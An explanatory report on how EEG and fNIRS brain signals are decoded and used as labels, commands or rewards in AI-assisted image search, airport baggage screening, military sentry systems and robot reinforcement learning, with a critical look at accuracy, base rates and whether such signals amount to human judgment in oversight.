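# Brain signals as human judgment in the oversight of AI

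## How brain signals enter an AI system, and what oversight asks of people

A brain-computer interface is a direct link between a person's brain and an outside machine. Sensors pick up brain activity, and software converts it into something a computer can act on. According to the Council of the European Union's *From vision to reality* (2024), most development still happens in medicine, where these links help people who cannot move or speak. A smaller line of work puts the sensors on healthy people who work alongside an AI system. Engineers record how a person's brain responds to an image, a robot's movement or an AI's advice, and use the response as a label, a command or a warning, often before the person has said or done anything. When the software's output replaces human input like this, it is a brain-derived signal.

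One case comes from ELInfoNet's *Are You Ready for Workplace Brain Scanning?*, a repost of an article that the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran in December 2022. Sergey Vaisman sits in an office in Herzliya, Israel, wearing a headset with seven recording channels. X-ray images of luggage flash past at three a second, a technique called rapid serial presentation. Vaisman says nothing and presses nothing. When the stream ends, the screen shows an album of the bags that the software picked out from his brain activity, and most of them turn out to hold hidden firearms. (Vaisman is not an airport screener. He runs research and development at InnerEye, the company that sells the system, so this was a demonstration by the seller.)

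One reason to leave out the button is to save time. Vaisman estimated that the brain takes about 300 milliseconds to process a complex image, and planning and making a movement adds to that. *A Cross-Session Dataset for Collaborative Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes another problem, which is that reaction times vary, so a button press does not show which image prompted it. At ten images a second, a press that comes 200 milliseconds later than usual would be matched to an image two places after the right one.

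### From scalp voltage to a flagged bag

Nearly all of this work uses electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode produces a series of voltages over time. Some of the image-search studies used caps with 64 or 128 electrodes, while the company Emotiv sells earbuds that record two channels. The responses that matter here are only a few millionths of a volt, and blinks or facial muscles can obscure them. Engineers therefore clean the recording first. They filter out frequencies they don't need, then subtract the traces of eye movement or discard the stretches that contain a blink.

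Next, researchers cut the recording into pieces, or epochs, each tied to one event. In *Multimodal Neural Network for Rapid Serial Visual Presentation Brain Computer Interface*, Manor, Mishali and Geva (2016) used epochs covering the 900 milliseconds after each satellite image appeared, which gave them a grid of 64 electrodes by 64 points in time for every image. They showed some of their images at ten a second, so eight more images appeared before the first one's epoch was over. The responses therefore overlap, and the software has to separate them.

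It looks in the epoch for an event-related potential, a change in voltage that follows an event at a fairly regular delay. The classic way to see one is to average the voltage over many epochs. In *Through A Scanner Quickly*, Trumbo, Matzen and colleagues showed luggage X-rays to twelve working US airport screeners. Some of the bags contained a weapon, and the researchers compared responses to these with responses to scans of the same bags with the weapon removed. Any reliable difference between the two averaged curves must come from the weapon. They found a P300, a voltage change that peaks roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds after a person encounters a rare item they were looking for, with a weapon of typical appearance, but no difference with a weapon type that varies more in appearance.

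The P300 depends on the task. The person has to be attending to the images and sorting them, and the targets have to be rare. The wave is also much the same whatever the target is. Manor and colleagues told their viewers to look for buildings, but if they had asked for roads, a road would have produced the same kind of wave. A P300 can therefore be read as "gun" only because someone told the viewer beforehand to look for guns.

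The second signal in wide use is the error-related potential, a brain response to making or seeing an error. *Error-related potentials* (Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues, 2022) lists four situations that produce it: a person notices their own slip as they make it, learns from feedback that an earlier choice was wrong, watches another person or a machine make a mistake, or sees a brain-computer interface do something they didn't expect. The last two are the useful ones for human oversight of a machine.

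A working system cannot average over dozens of repetitions, because each bag goes past only once. In a single epoch, noise and unrelated brain activity usually hide the P300, and its size and timing vary between people and within one person. The chain therefore needs a decoder, a classifier trained on examples to turn one stretch of brain activity into a score or a category.

*Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019) describes every step of such a process. Fifteen volunteers steered a robotic arm towards a target by moving their own right hand. In 30% of the trials, the software cut off their control at an unexpected moment, and the robot's hand stopped and rose five centimetres. The researchers trained a separate decoder for each person on the first 240 trials of their session. From each trial they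 took the voltage at 61 electrodes at every time point in a 450-millisecond window, well over 13,000 numbers, and reduced these to about 140. A linear classifier then learned to separate error trials from correct ones.

In the remaining trials the decoder ran live. Every 18 milliseconds it estimated the probability that the latest window belonged to an error. If the probability was above a threshold for two windows in a row, that counted as a detection, and the person regained control of the robot.

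Setting the threshold takes a good deal of judgment, which is easy to overlook. Lopes-Dias and colleagues tried 41 values between 0 and 1 on each person's training data. For each value, they calculated the share of errors caught and the share of correct trials that passed without a false alarm, smoothed both figures, and kept the value with the highest product of the two. That rule is sensible for a laboratory, but it gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. A setting that catches 90% of errors and leaves 70% of correct trials undisturbed scores 0.63, the same as one that catches 70% of errors and leaves 90% of correct trials undisturbed. These settings would have very different effects at an airport, and the person who chooses between them need not be the one wearing the cap.

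With the chosen thresholds, the decoders caught 70% of the errors on average, and 86.8% of the correct trials passed without a false alarm. The usefulness of these rates depends on how common errors are. In a hundred trials with the experiment's mix of correct and erroneous trials, the decoders would catch 21 errors and raise about 9 false alarms in correct trials. If only one trial in a hundred contained an error, they would raise about 13 false alarms and catch an average of 0.7 errors. The researchers hid the false alarms from the volunteers so that the experiment would run smoothly.

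The Council of the European Union's paper cites estimates that 15 to 30% of people may not produce brain signals robust enough to run a brain-computer interface reliably.

### Active, reactive and passive interfaces

These systems are usually classified by what the person has to do. The international standard for the field, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Brain-computer interfaces — Vocabulary* (2025), lists three main types. An active interface requires users to change their brain activity on purpose, for instance by imagining a hand movement to shift a cursor. A reactive interface decodes the response to a specific stimulus. A passive interface monitors the user's mental state without requiring any deliberate change.

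The reactive and passive categories overlap. A system that waits for the brain's response to an X-ray image is reactive under the standard's wording, but like a passive system, it does not require people to change their brain activity deliberately. Manor and colleagues call their own image search passive. Questions about judgment depend on whether people are using the response to tell the machine something.

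A P300 alone doesn't show whether a person meant to tell the machine something. *Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller* describes a system that shows the user a grid of letters and flashes its rows and columns in random order. A flash that includes the letter the user wants produces a P300, and over repeated flashes the software works out the letter. This is the same wave as in the luggage case, but the speller's user has picked a letter, wants the machine to have it, and can see on the screen whether the machine got it right. Vaisman wanted to find guns in general. He formed no intention about the forty-third bag, and at three images a second he could hardly have done so.

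### Decision, data, or evidence about the overseer

A second division cuts across the first, and concerns what happens to the decoder's output once it exists.

A brain signal can serve as a decision that triggers an action. In the robot experiment, for example, a detection handed control back with no further step. Soldiers may one day steer uncrewed vehicles by neural command. Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, count this among the most probable military uses of brain-computer interfaces, but add that most military applications are still in early research.

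The output can serve as data that labels an example or rewards a machine that is learning. Its effect then comes later, through training. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a robot arm learned by trial and error to reach around obstacles. Adding decoded error-related potentials to the arm's reward made it learn faster than rewarding success alone. Such signals are appealing, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), because people produce them "automatically and involuntarily", so nobody has to stop work to give feedback. It is less clear whether an involuntary response can also be a judgment.

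A brain signal can also serve as evidence about the overseer's attention, workload or doubt. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026) used EEG to estimate the mental load of people writing software with an AI, relative to a period of rest with eyes open. That estimate is about their workload, not their opinion of the code. The distinction is less clear in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), a virtual-reality experiment with drone operators. Some operators followed an AI that was wrong, while their brain responses still differed between targets and non-targets. Those responses could be read as evidence that the operators were being misled, or as a better answer than the one they gave.

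One headset can fill all three roles in a single session. InnerEye's system flags the bag, and the company also uses the viewer's uncertainty to train its AI models. If the viewer blinks or loses concentration, the system records the lapse and shows the missed images again. Distinguishing the roles is useful because a mistake causes different harm in each. A false detection that triggers an action immediately harms the bag's owner. A stray error among thousands of training labels may have little effect, but the model will learn a consistent bias. A wrong reading of someone's attention is primarily a false claim about that person.

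### The person in the loop

The usual terms for human oversight come from debates about autonomous weapons. A person is in the loop if the machine cannot act until that person gives the command, on the loop if the machine acts by itself while the person supervises and can stop it, and out of the loop if the person has no part. The same equipment can fit different categories depending on how its output is used. Suppose a viewer's brain signals flag images of bags. If a colleague looks at each flagged image and decides which bags to open, that colleague is in the loop, and the brain signals have only sorted the images. If the flags instead operate a gate that diverts bags off the belt, the viewer's brain response has become the command, and whether anyone is in the loop depends on whether such a response can count as giving a command.

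One reason to involve a person, even when a machine is faster and often more accurate, is the hope that the person will understand the context. A person may know that the odd shape in the suitcase is a prosthetic leg, or that the figure on the drone's screen is carrying a shovel, because people know things that no one thought to put in the training data. InnerEye argues similarly for its own product, saying that a classifier can find guns, but an experienced human can notice that something is vaguely suspicious without knowing what it is.

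Rule-makers also want a supervisor who can refuse, because one who can never say no only adds delay. The supervisor needs time to refuse and a way to do it. When a bag gets through or a missile hits the wrong vehicle, victims and courts want a person who can explain the choice and bear the consequences. For weapons, the debated standard of meaningful human control addresses these concerns by requiring that human influence over the use of force be more than nominal.

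All of this takes time, and newer systems leave less of it. Mantellassi and Madziwa describe battlefields with ever more data and ever shorter decisions, where some analysts now regard the human as the most inefficient element. That leaves a military or an airport with an awkward choice between slowing the machine to human speed and removing the human. Brain-derived signals seem to avoid this choice, because a person wearing a cap that records them can stay involved while the system runs at three or ten images a second.

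Whether it is an escape depends on whether the signals the cap collects yield the human judgment that oversight rules call for, or only a measurement taken from a human. The viewer has trained eyes and years of experience, and some of that experience surely shapes the response. But the viewer sees each bag for a third of a second, takes no action on it, and learns which bags the software flagged only when the stream ends. Other people have trained the decoder and may have set the threshold.

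## Recognition signals used to label images and flag threats

Every brain-assisted image search starts with an instruction, because a P300 marks only what the viewer was told to look for. In the experiment behind *Spatio-Temporal Progressive Attention Model for EEG Classification in Rapid Serial Visual Presentation* (2025), twenty students at Xidian University in China watched infrared images at five a second. In each block, one of five types of object was the target and the other four were background. The same picture should therefore produce a P300 only in blocks where its object is the target.

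Viewers see three to ten images a second. To keep their attention from drifting, researchers ask them to count the targets silently or, as in *EEGFaceSem* (2026), to make a mental note of each match. Targets must be rare to produce a P300. Sajda, Pohlmeyer and colleagues (*In a Blink of an Eye and a Switch of a Transistor*, 2010) typically used blocks of 100 images with fewer than five targets in each. They added filler images to keep that proportion, because viewers may lose focus when targets are too rare.

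Their software takes the second of EEG that follows each image and cuts it into ten windows of 100 milliseconds. Within each window it multiplies the voltage at each of 64 electrodes by a weight and adds up the results. Then it weights the ten window totals and adds those:

score = Σₖ vₖ Σᵢ wₖᵢ xₖᵢ

Here xₖᵢ is the voltage at electrode i averaged over window k, wₖᵢ is the weight for that electrode in that window, and vₖ is the weight for the whole window. Using 25 to 35 practice blocks in which the researchers know where the targets are, the software chooses weights that make targets score higher than everything else. The practice images don't need to resemble those in the real search, because the P300 is much the same whatever the target is. The score therefore measures how closely one second of EEG resembles the seconds that followed known targets, and does not describe the picture.

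An operator can rank the images by score or flag every image that scores above a threshold. The scores can also serve as training labels for a vision model. Having a person look at the images a second time is optional. Sajda and colleagues put the ranked list inside the software that image analysts already use, so an analyst could jump from one high-scoring location to the next and zoom in before confirming anything.

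### Targets that come too close together

Showing images quickly causes a problem called the attentional blink. When people watch about ten items a second and spot a target, they often miss another target that appears about 200 to 500 milliseconds later, although they would have seen it easily on its own. They often do see a second target that follows within about 100 milliseconds. In 1995 the psychologists Marvin Chun and Mary Potter explained the effect with two stages. People briefly recognise almost every item, but they can report an item only after it passes through a slower second stage. While the first target occupies that stage, the next items overwrite the second target.

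At ten images a second, viewers are more likely to miss a target if it appears roughly two to five pictures after another target. At three a second, this affects only the next picture, which also stays on the screen for longer. If 1% of the pictures in a shuffled stream are targets, only about 4% of those targets will follow another closely enough to be affected, even at the faster speed, so the overall loss is small.

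But real targets, such as missile launchers, cluster. If tiles from one satellite image are shown in order, a viewer who spots one launcher can miss the next. The P300 to a missed target is usually weak or absent, so the decoder usually misses it too. Shuffling the tiles helps. Showing them twice in different orders helps more but halves the speed.

### Forests, missile sites and sentries

In *Cortically coupled computer vision for rapid image search*, Gerson, Parra and Sajda (2006) used 59 sensors to record the brain activity of five people viewing pictures of forests, some with a person in them. They then sorted 2,500 images by scores based on these recordings. On average, 92% of the images with a person ended up among the first 250. Healy and Smeaton call this work seminal in *Optimising the Number of Channels in EEG-Augmented Image Search*.

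The 92% is the share of pictures with people in them that landed in the first tenth of the reordered set, not the accuracy. If 50 of the 2,500 pictures had a person in them, the first 250 would contain 46 of those and 204 pictures of empty forest, and the other four would be somewhere in the remaining 2,250. This reordering is still very useful for someone who has to search the whole set anyway.

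DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a prototype because intelligence analysts had more satellite imagery than they could look at. In 2006 Sajda told MIT Technology Review that the aim was to speed up visual search by 300% and to find things analysts consider unusual as well as specific targets.

By 2010 the group had tested the system on a task closer to an analyst's job. Five people searched for surface-to-air missile sites in a satellite image of 27,552 by 16,324 pixels. With the full system, they found sites about four times as fast as they did unaided, without more false alarms.

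It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from the brain signals. A vision program had already searched the image and picked the 40 most promising spots. The researchers mixed these with 760 filler images and showed all 800 at five per second. At a threshold low enough to keep every real site, the EEG scores removed about half of the vision program's false positives. But the stream took two minutes and forty seconds to watch, and an analyst who looked at each of the 40 spots for three seconds would have finished in two minutes.

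Sajda and colleagues also tried the reverse order, with the EEG first and the vision program second. Of the 20 tiles with the highest EEG scores in a search for helipads, nine had no helipad. The vision program then compared the tiles with one another, reversed the brain-derived labels that fitted worst, and produced a new top 20 with only three errors. Pohlmeyer, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Closing the loop in cortically-coupled computer vision*, extended this into a loop that re-ranked the database by brain scores and visual similarity in turn. The helipad results improved because the software overrode some of the viewer's responses without consulting the viewer.

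DARPA's other large project, CT2WS, was for sentries. According to *DARPA Announces Success of Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS)* (2011), a statement by its developer, HRL, the system combined a 120-megapixel camera, software that picked out possible threats, and an EEG cap that recorded when the operator detected one. *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012) reports that the camera and software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour, many of them over birds and swaying branches. With a person wearing the cap, false alarms fell to five out of 2,304 events an hour, and the system recognised 91% of targets.

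Those figures compare software alone with software plus a person, so they don't isolate what the cap added. Events came at 2,304 an hour, or one every 1.6 seconds on average, which is slow enough for most people to press a button. The natural test would have been to give the same person a button and no cap. The task was also less demanding than sentry duty. According to MIT Technology Review's *Sentry System Combines a Human Brain with Computer Vision* (2012), the participant reviewed footage that the researchers had recorded at military test sites. DARPA said the technology was moving to the Army's Night Vision Lab, so it was going to another laboratory rather than to soldiers on guard.

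### Brain responses as training labels

Vision models need labelled examples, and labelling by hand is slow. In *An EEG-based Image Annotation System* (2017), Parekh, Subramanian and colleagues tried to speed up the labelling with a 14-channel consumer EEG headset. Five students watched ten images a second and counted pizzas, pandas or sofas. Each test had 2,500 images, 200 of which showed the object being counted.

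The headline result is an F1-score of 0.88. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of targets found. EEG alone gave an F1 of 0.71 on the easier of two image collections. The average precision and recall for that result correspond to roughly 162 targets found, 38 missed and 83 wrong flags.

The rest of the improvement came from a vision network, which turned each flagged image into a list of visual features. The software then split the flagged images into two clusters, on the assumption that real targets look alike. Discarding the cluster of apparent mistakes raised precision from 0.66 to 0.99. Recall stayed at 0.81 because the vision network received only images that the EEG had already flagged, so it could not recover the 38 missed targets.

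Parekh and colleagues also trained the decoder on responses to one category, such as pandas, and tested it on another, such as pizzas. Average F1 fell only from about 0.88 to 0.85. This transfer is useful for labeling new categories, but it also means the decoder learned very little that is specific to either category.

InnerEye, the company behind the luggage demonstration, also uses the size of the score, producing what it calls soft labels. Vaisman's *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Using Brain-Generated Labels* describes a rule that labels an image "target" with a weight of c if its EEG score c reaches the threshold, and "non-target" with a weight of 1 − c if it doesn't. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.95 and 0.55 both give a target label, with weights of 0.95 and 0.55 respectively. During training, the vision model's error on each image counts in proportion to the image's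 weight.

Vaisman reports that the weights correlate with people's confidence, and the company presents them as a way to teach a model human doubt. Some weights surely reflect doubt, but a middling score can also come from a weak P300, a loose electrode or a noisy second of recording, and the vision model cannot distinguish these causes.

Vaisman's example is a search for sports cars among 2,800 pictures of cars. After each round of training, the system showed the viewer only the images for which the vision model's predictions were least certain. Vaisman measures performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a random target above a random non-target. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The model reached 0.80 after 4.2 minutes and 200 viewed images, and 0.92 after 20.6 minutes and 795 images, or 28% of the set. InnerEye says this is ten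 times as fast as manual labelling. Part of the speedup comes from choosing informative images, which would also make manual labelling faster.

### Airports, and what is in service

InnerEye applies the same kind of score to bags at airports. Symonds (2018), in *ICTS to present latest version of InnerEye threat detection system*, announced that the security company ICTS would show the headset at an airport trade fair. ICTS Europe's undated sales page, *The Future of Airport Security*, promises up to three images a second, five times the rate of current methods, with the same hit and false-alarm rates. The page doesn't give the hit or false-alarm rates or name an airport, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

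In the article that ELInfoNet reposted, InnerEye estimated a tenfold gain. The company also said that two experts, working redundantly, could cover 15 scanners. If both watch every bag at three images a second without pausing, each scanner can process 720 bags an hour, though sessions last 20 minutes at most. The article mentioned pilot projects at a handful of airports in 2022. No airport appears to have announced routine use since then.

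Airports have meanwhile adopted technology that does not use brain signals. In January 2026 SeeTrue (2026), a company that makes screening software, announced European certification for a program that automatically detects prohibited items in CT scans of bags. The company later said that several US airports had installed its software, which shows the results to the scanner's operator. PNNL (2026), a US government laboratory, describes a system that relieves the time pressure for some US-bound flights by doing some of the baggage screening while the plane is in the air. It now covers routes from London and Seoul.

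The US military still funds EEG research, but not necessarily for finding targets. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) reports a $1.2 million US Air Force project with the company Neurable to study whether headphones with electrodes can track service members' cognitive fitness.

Current vision software has probably removed most of the need for a brain signal when someone can name the target in advance. Rapid presentation also requires viewers to know what to look for, and software doesn't tire after 20 minutes or have an attentional blink. A person might still do better with a bag that is odd in a way nobody thought to specify, as InnerEye argues. There is the least evidence for this, because the experiments described above told viewers what to find. In 2010, Sajda and colleagues still described detecting undefined targets as work in progress.

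Some newer decoders also use vision models. *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI* (2025) combines EEG with a model trained on pictures and text, so that a decoder can switch from detecting planes to detecting cars or people without new calibration. This may well work better, but if the software can also recognise the plane, a high score doesn't clearly reflect the viewer's response.

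### Outside the laboratory

Most published results come from people sitting still and looking at pictures chosen for convenience. For example, participants in PhysioNet's *EEG Signals from an RSVP Task* (2017), a dataset researchers still cite in 2026, viewed aerial photographs of London with planes pasted in.

In *From lab to life*, Awais, Ward and colleagues tested what happens when viewers move. Ten people looked for cars in images shown at four per second. The average AUC was 0.85 when they sat still, with individual scores from 0.66 to 0.95. It fell to 0.81 when they waved their arms or talked, and to 0.63 when they moved their heads. During head movement, 90% of the epochs exceeded the researchers' noise limit.

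Even the talking was easier than ordinary conversation. Awais, Redmond and colleagues explain in *AMBER* that the viewers were counting the target images aloud, so their speech kept them on the task. A screener talking with a colleague about something unrelated might do worse.

Differences between people can be larger than any of these effects. In *Target Selection with a Disappearing-Stimulus Mixed-Reality P300 Interface* (2026), six people wearing mixed-reality headsets selected cells in a grid. The system could combine 15 rounds of flashes for each selection, an option that image search doesn't have, and it got 18 of 48 selections right. Three people individually did better than chance, and two got no selections right.

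### One hour at ten images a second

Suppose a viewer watches 36,000 images in an hour, 1% of which contain a target, and the decoder catches 90% of the targets but wrongly flags 5% of the other images. It then finds 324 of the 360 targets and wrongly flags 1,782 other images, so about 15% of the flagged images contain a target.

After the hour of fast viewing, checking all 2,106 flags at three seconds each takes about 105 minutes. The two steps together take under three hours, compared with 30 hours to look at every image for three seconds.

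The assumed rates of 90% detection and 5% false alarms are optimistic. If the scores of targets and non-targets follow two normal curves of equal width, reaching those rates requires an AUC of about 0.98. Awais and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.85 in people sitting still. Under the same assumption, a decoder with that AUC and 5% false alarms would catch only about 43% of the targets. Sajda and colleagues got an AUC of 0.76 with the method they ran live, and 0.91 with a better method that was too slow for live use at the time.

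The share of targets matters just as much, and guns in hand luggage are far rarer than one bag in a hundred. The table uses a false-alarm rate of 5% throughout.

| Case | Targets | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Flags that are right | Time to check flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% targets, 90% caught | 360 | 324 | 36 | 1,782 | 15% | 105 min |
| 1% targets, 43% caught | 360 | 155 | 205 | 1,782 | 8% | 97 min |
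| 1 target in 10,000, 90% caught | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1,800 | 0.2% | 90 min |

In the last case, a reviewer would go through more than 500 flags for each real target. The viewer would see a target only about once every 17 minutes and might well have stopped paying attention by then. An airport would have to plant test images in the stream to keep the viewer engaged.

### What a high score leaves out

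At best, a high score means that an image matches what the viewer was told to look for. It does not establish that the image shows a threat or that someone should act on it. A gun-shaped outline on an X-ray could be a real gun, a toy or a starting pistol, and the owner of a real gun may be a police officer with permission to carry it. Someone then has to choose between opening the bag, calling the police and letting it go. A viewer who was told only to look for guns and saw the bag for a third of a second has considered none of this.

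A picture can score high without matching the target. Sajda and colleagues describe the P300 as an orienting response, a shift of attention, which things other than targets can also cause. The flagged pictures in their illustration include soldiers, who might be the target, and a man with an interesting hairstyle.

A match also doesn't show which kind of target the viewer saw. In *Exploring EEG and Eye Movement Fusion for Multi-Class Target RSVP-BCI* (2025), viewers had to find both civil and non-civil aircraft in aerial images. Both are targets, so both should produce a P300, and the researchers also recorded eye movements to help separate the classes. An analyst may mainly need to know whether an aircraft is an airliner or a bomber. The distinction matters even more if the signal fires a weapon, because no later step can then supply the missing information.

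### What a second look restores

A second look can supply a lot of it. The reviewer can take three seconds or thirty, zoom in, ask the passenger, and decide that the flag was wrong. That decision is deliberate, and the reviewer can explain it. But the work is tedious. In the first row of the table, 11 of every 13 flags are false, and a reviewer who has just dismissed ten harmless bags may dismiss the next one too quickly.

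The reviewer also sees only what the decoder flagged. In that same case, 36 targets remain among 33,894 unflagged images. A spot check of 1,000 unflagged images would find about one target, so without planted test images the operator would have little idea how many targets were being missed. An analyst with a ranked set of images can keep going down the list if there is time, so a miss may only delay finding the target, whereas at a checkpoint the missed bag has already gone through.

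A lower threshold would catch more targets but raise more false alarms. A second viewer could also help. If two people watched the same stream and their misses were unrelated, only about 4 of the 360 targets would be missed by both, while false alarms would rise from 1,782 to about 3,475. But their misses are probably related. The airport screeners whom Trumbo, Matzen and colleagues recorded showed no reliable P300 to one type of weapon that varies in appearance, and a second screener with the same training might well overlook the same bags.

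Leaving a bag unflagged is also a decision to let it on the plane, and nobody reviews that decision. In the example, the decoder's low score is therefore final for about 94% of the images.

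## Error signals used to reward and correct learning machines

Researchers can train robots with brain-signal decoders that are too inaccurate for screening luggage. A decoder at a checkpoint gets one chance at each bag, but a robot learning to pick up a can makes thousands of attempts, so one misread brain response does much less harm.

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Engineers have to write the rule that produces the reward. A sparse rule rewards only the finished task, which an agent that starts by acting at random may never complete. A dense rule also rewards progress, but someone has to define progress for each new task. Error-related potentials might provide rewards during the task without such a definition, because the brain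 of a person watching a robot arm swing towards a bottle responds within a second, before the attempt has succeeded or failed.

### From an error response to a reward

In the basic set-up, a person wearing an EEG cap watches the agent act. After each action, the decoder estimates p, the probability that the person's brain registered an error. The software converts p into a feedback value f and adds it to the task reward r:

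r′ = r + αf

The agent learns from the total reward, r′. The engineers choose the weight α, which sets how much the brain signal affects that total. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, f is 0.5 − p, where p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that an action was an error. If α is 0.3, an action with a 90% chance of being an error loses 0.12 points, and one with a 10% chance gains 0.12. At p = 0.5, when the decoder rates an error and a correct action as equally likely, the reward does not change.

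Chatbot developers usually collect human feedback by asking evaluators to compare outputs. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that evaluators choose which of two outputs they prefer, and a reward model learns from many such choices to score outputs that nobody has rated. Evaluators see finished outputs and can reread both before answering, whereas an error-related potential follows a single action, with no alternative to compare it with. Someone may well prefer the slower of two routes because it feels safer, but if neither route contains an error, the brain signal doesn't reveal that preference.

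### Learning from an unreliable decoder

Suppose the decoder reports an error after 75% of wrong actions and 25% of right ones, and each report takes one point from the agent. The agent then loses an average of 0.75 points for a wrong action and 0.25 for a right one. Because of this 0.5-point difference, the agent still moves towards the right actions over many attempts.

A single report is poor evidence when mistakes are rare. If one action in ten is wrong, three reports in four are false. But the average penalty for each action doesn't depend on how common wrong actions are. After 25 tries of a wrong action and 25 of a right one, the expected difference between their average penalties is 0.5, about four times its standard deviation, so chance will hardly ever reverse their order.

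With a weight of α, the difference becomes α times the gap between the rates at which the decoder reports errors after wrong and right actions. With α = 0.3 and a gap of 0.5, the difference is 0.15. A worse decoder narrows the gap and slows learning. If the decoder reports errors equally often after right and wrong actions, the machine learns nothing from its reports.

Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as an error response to a good movement that always looks odd.

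### Robots with a live viewer

The best-known early experiment corrected a robot without training it. In 2017, researchers at MIT and Boston University had people in EEG caps watch a robot called Baxter choose between two options. When the decoder detected an error response, the robot switched to the other option. An error signal was enough to determine the correction because there were only two options.

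When the robot has more options, someone has to indicate the right one. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes a later study in which the robot Baxter chose among several drilling targets and the supervisor corrected it with hand gestures, read from muscle activity. The robot ended up at the correct target 97.3% of the time. The error decoder averaged only about 54% accuracy in a test with two people, so most of the correction probably came from the deliberate gestures.

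The review also covers robots that learned from live brain signals. In one series of experiments, people made gestures to a robot that had not been programmed with their meanings. The robot's reward was the error response decoded from the person's brain signals when it acted, and it gradually learned to match gestures to actions. The decoder was right about 87% of the time, and robots learned better when it was more accurate. In another study, an arm learned to move along a line to a target in about nine rounds, although its decoder was right only about 60% of the time, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. All thirteen studies in the review took place in laboratories.

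### Robots trained on recordings

Two 2025 experiments from Korea University tried harder tasks, but without live viewers. Both used the same public EEG recordings of twelve people watching a real robot and fed them to an agent that controlled a simulated arm.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, had the arm pick up a red can and carry it to a mark without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. They tested each person's recordings with a decoder trained on the other eleven people. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with brain feedback, 54% with a hand-written dense reward and none with a sparse reward. (The thesis *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* reports the same experiment, so it isn't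 separate evidence.)

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* compares different values of α on a similar task:

| Weight α | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

A weight of 0.3 worked best, though results varied so much between runs that the smaller differences may be due to chance. At 0.5, the arm failed more often than with no brain feedback, but it also had the fewest collisions. A heavily weighted, noisy penalty probably makes the agent attempt less, which would explain both results.

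Kim and colleagues used the same recordings and got their best results with a weight of 0.7, the highest they tried. They calculated f differently, as 1 − p, so the weights in the two experiments are not directly comparable. Engineers adjust α until the robot does well by their own criteria, so it clearly doesn't measure how much a person's opinion deserves to count.

A bigger problem with using recordings is that the twelve people never saw the simulated arm. For their EEG to carry any information about its movements, some rule had to match error recordings with bad movements. That rule determined which movements counted as bad, and the EEG only added realistic noise. This is a fair test of whether an agent can learn despite the noise, but it can't show what people watching this arm would have taught it.

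### Near-infrared signals

Researchers at Tufts University have tried functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) instead of EEG. It shines infrared light through the forehead and measures changes in blood flow at the front of the brain. Movement disrupts it less than EEG, but the signal arrives five to seven seconds late, and by then a character in a fast game has made many more moves.

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded brain signals from 25 people who watched or steered a robot arm and two video-game agents. Their decoders separated good from bad performance with an average F1-score of 0.67. The score fell to 0.46 when the decoders had to distinguish three levels of performance.

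A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated arm. Adding the decoded signal to the reward, as in the formula above, made little or no difference. Adding it to the Q-value, the agent's estimate of how much reward an action will eventually bring, worked much better. When the researchers flipped some of the decoder's outputs at random, the improvement shrank as they flipped more, which is good evidence that it came from the decoded signal rather than from another feature of the set-up.

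Software supplied the labels that the decoder learned from, counting an action as good if it was close to what a near-optimal program would do. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are "not guaranteed to reflect the participant's true judgment". If a viewer thought a clumsy movement was acceptable, the training procedure treated that opinion as noise.

### Surprise, slips and disapproval

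In most of the robot studies that Achanccaray and colleagues review, engineers made the robot go wrong at random in 20 to 35% of trials. Because the mistakes were also the unexpected events, an EEG decoder trained on these trials cannot learn to tell a mistake from an unexpected event.

A shell game can separate errors from unexpected outcomes. *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions* (Albrecht and Bellebaum, 2020) used a version in which people watched a player track a ball under one of two moving shells. The viewers could always see the ball. In some blocks, the ball switched shells without the player noticing, so viewers expected him to choose the wrong one. An earlier study from the same laboratory found a larger brain response when a tricked player unexpectedly chose the right shell than when he chose the wrong one.

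Viewers might instead have been registering a mistake on the tricked player's behalf, since from his point of view the shell with the ball was the wrong choice. To test this, Albrecht and Bellebaum moved the shells more than three times as fast in half of the trials. The faster movement should weaken viewers' expectations, because the player has to guess more often, without changing which choices are right or wrong. According to *Slip or fallacy?*, a later study from the same laboratory, expectation may completely explain what had looked like a response to right and wrong.

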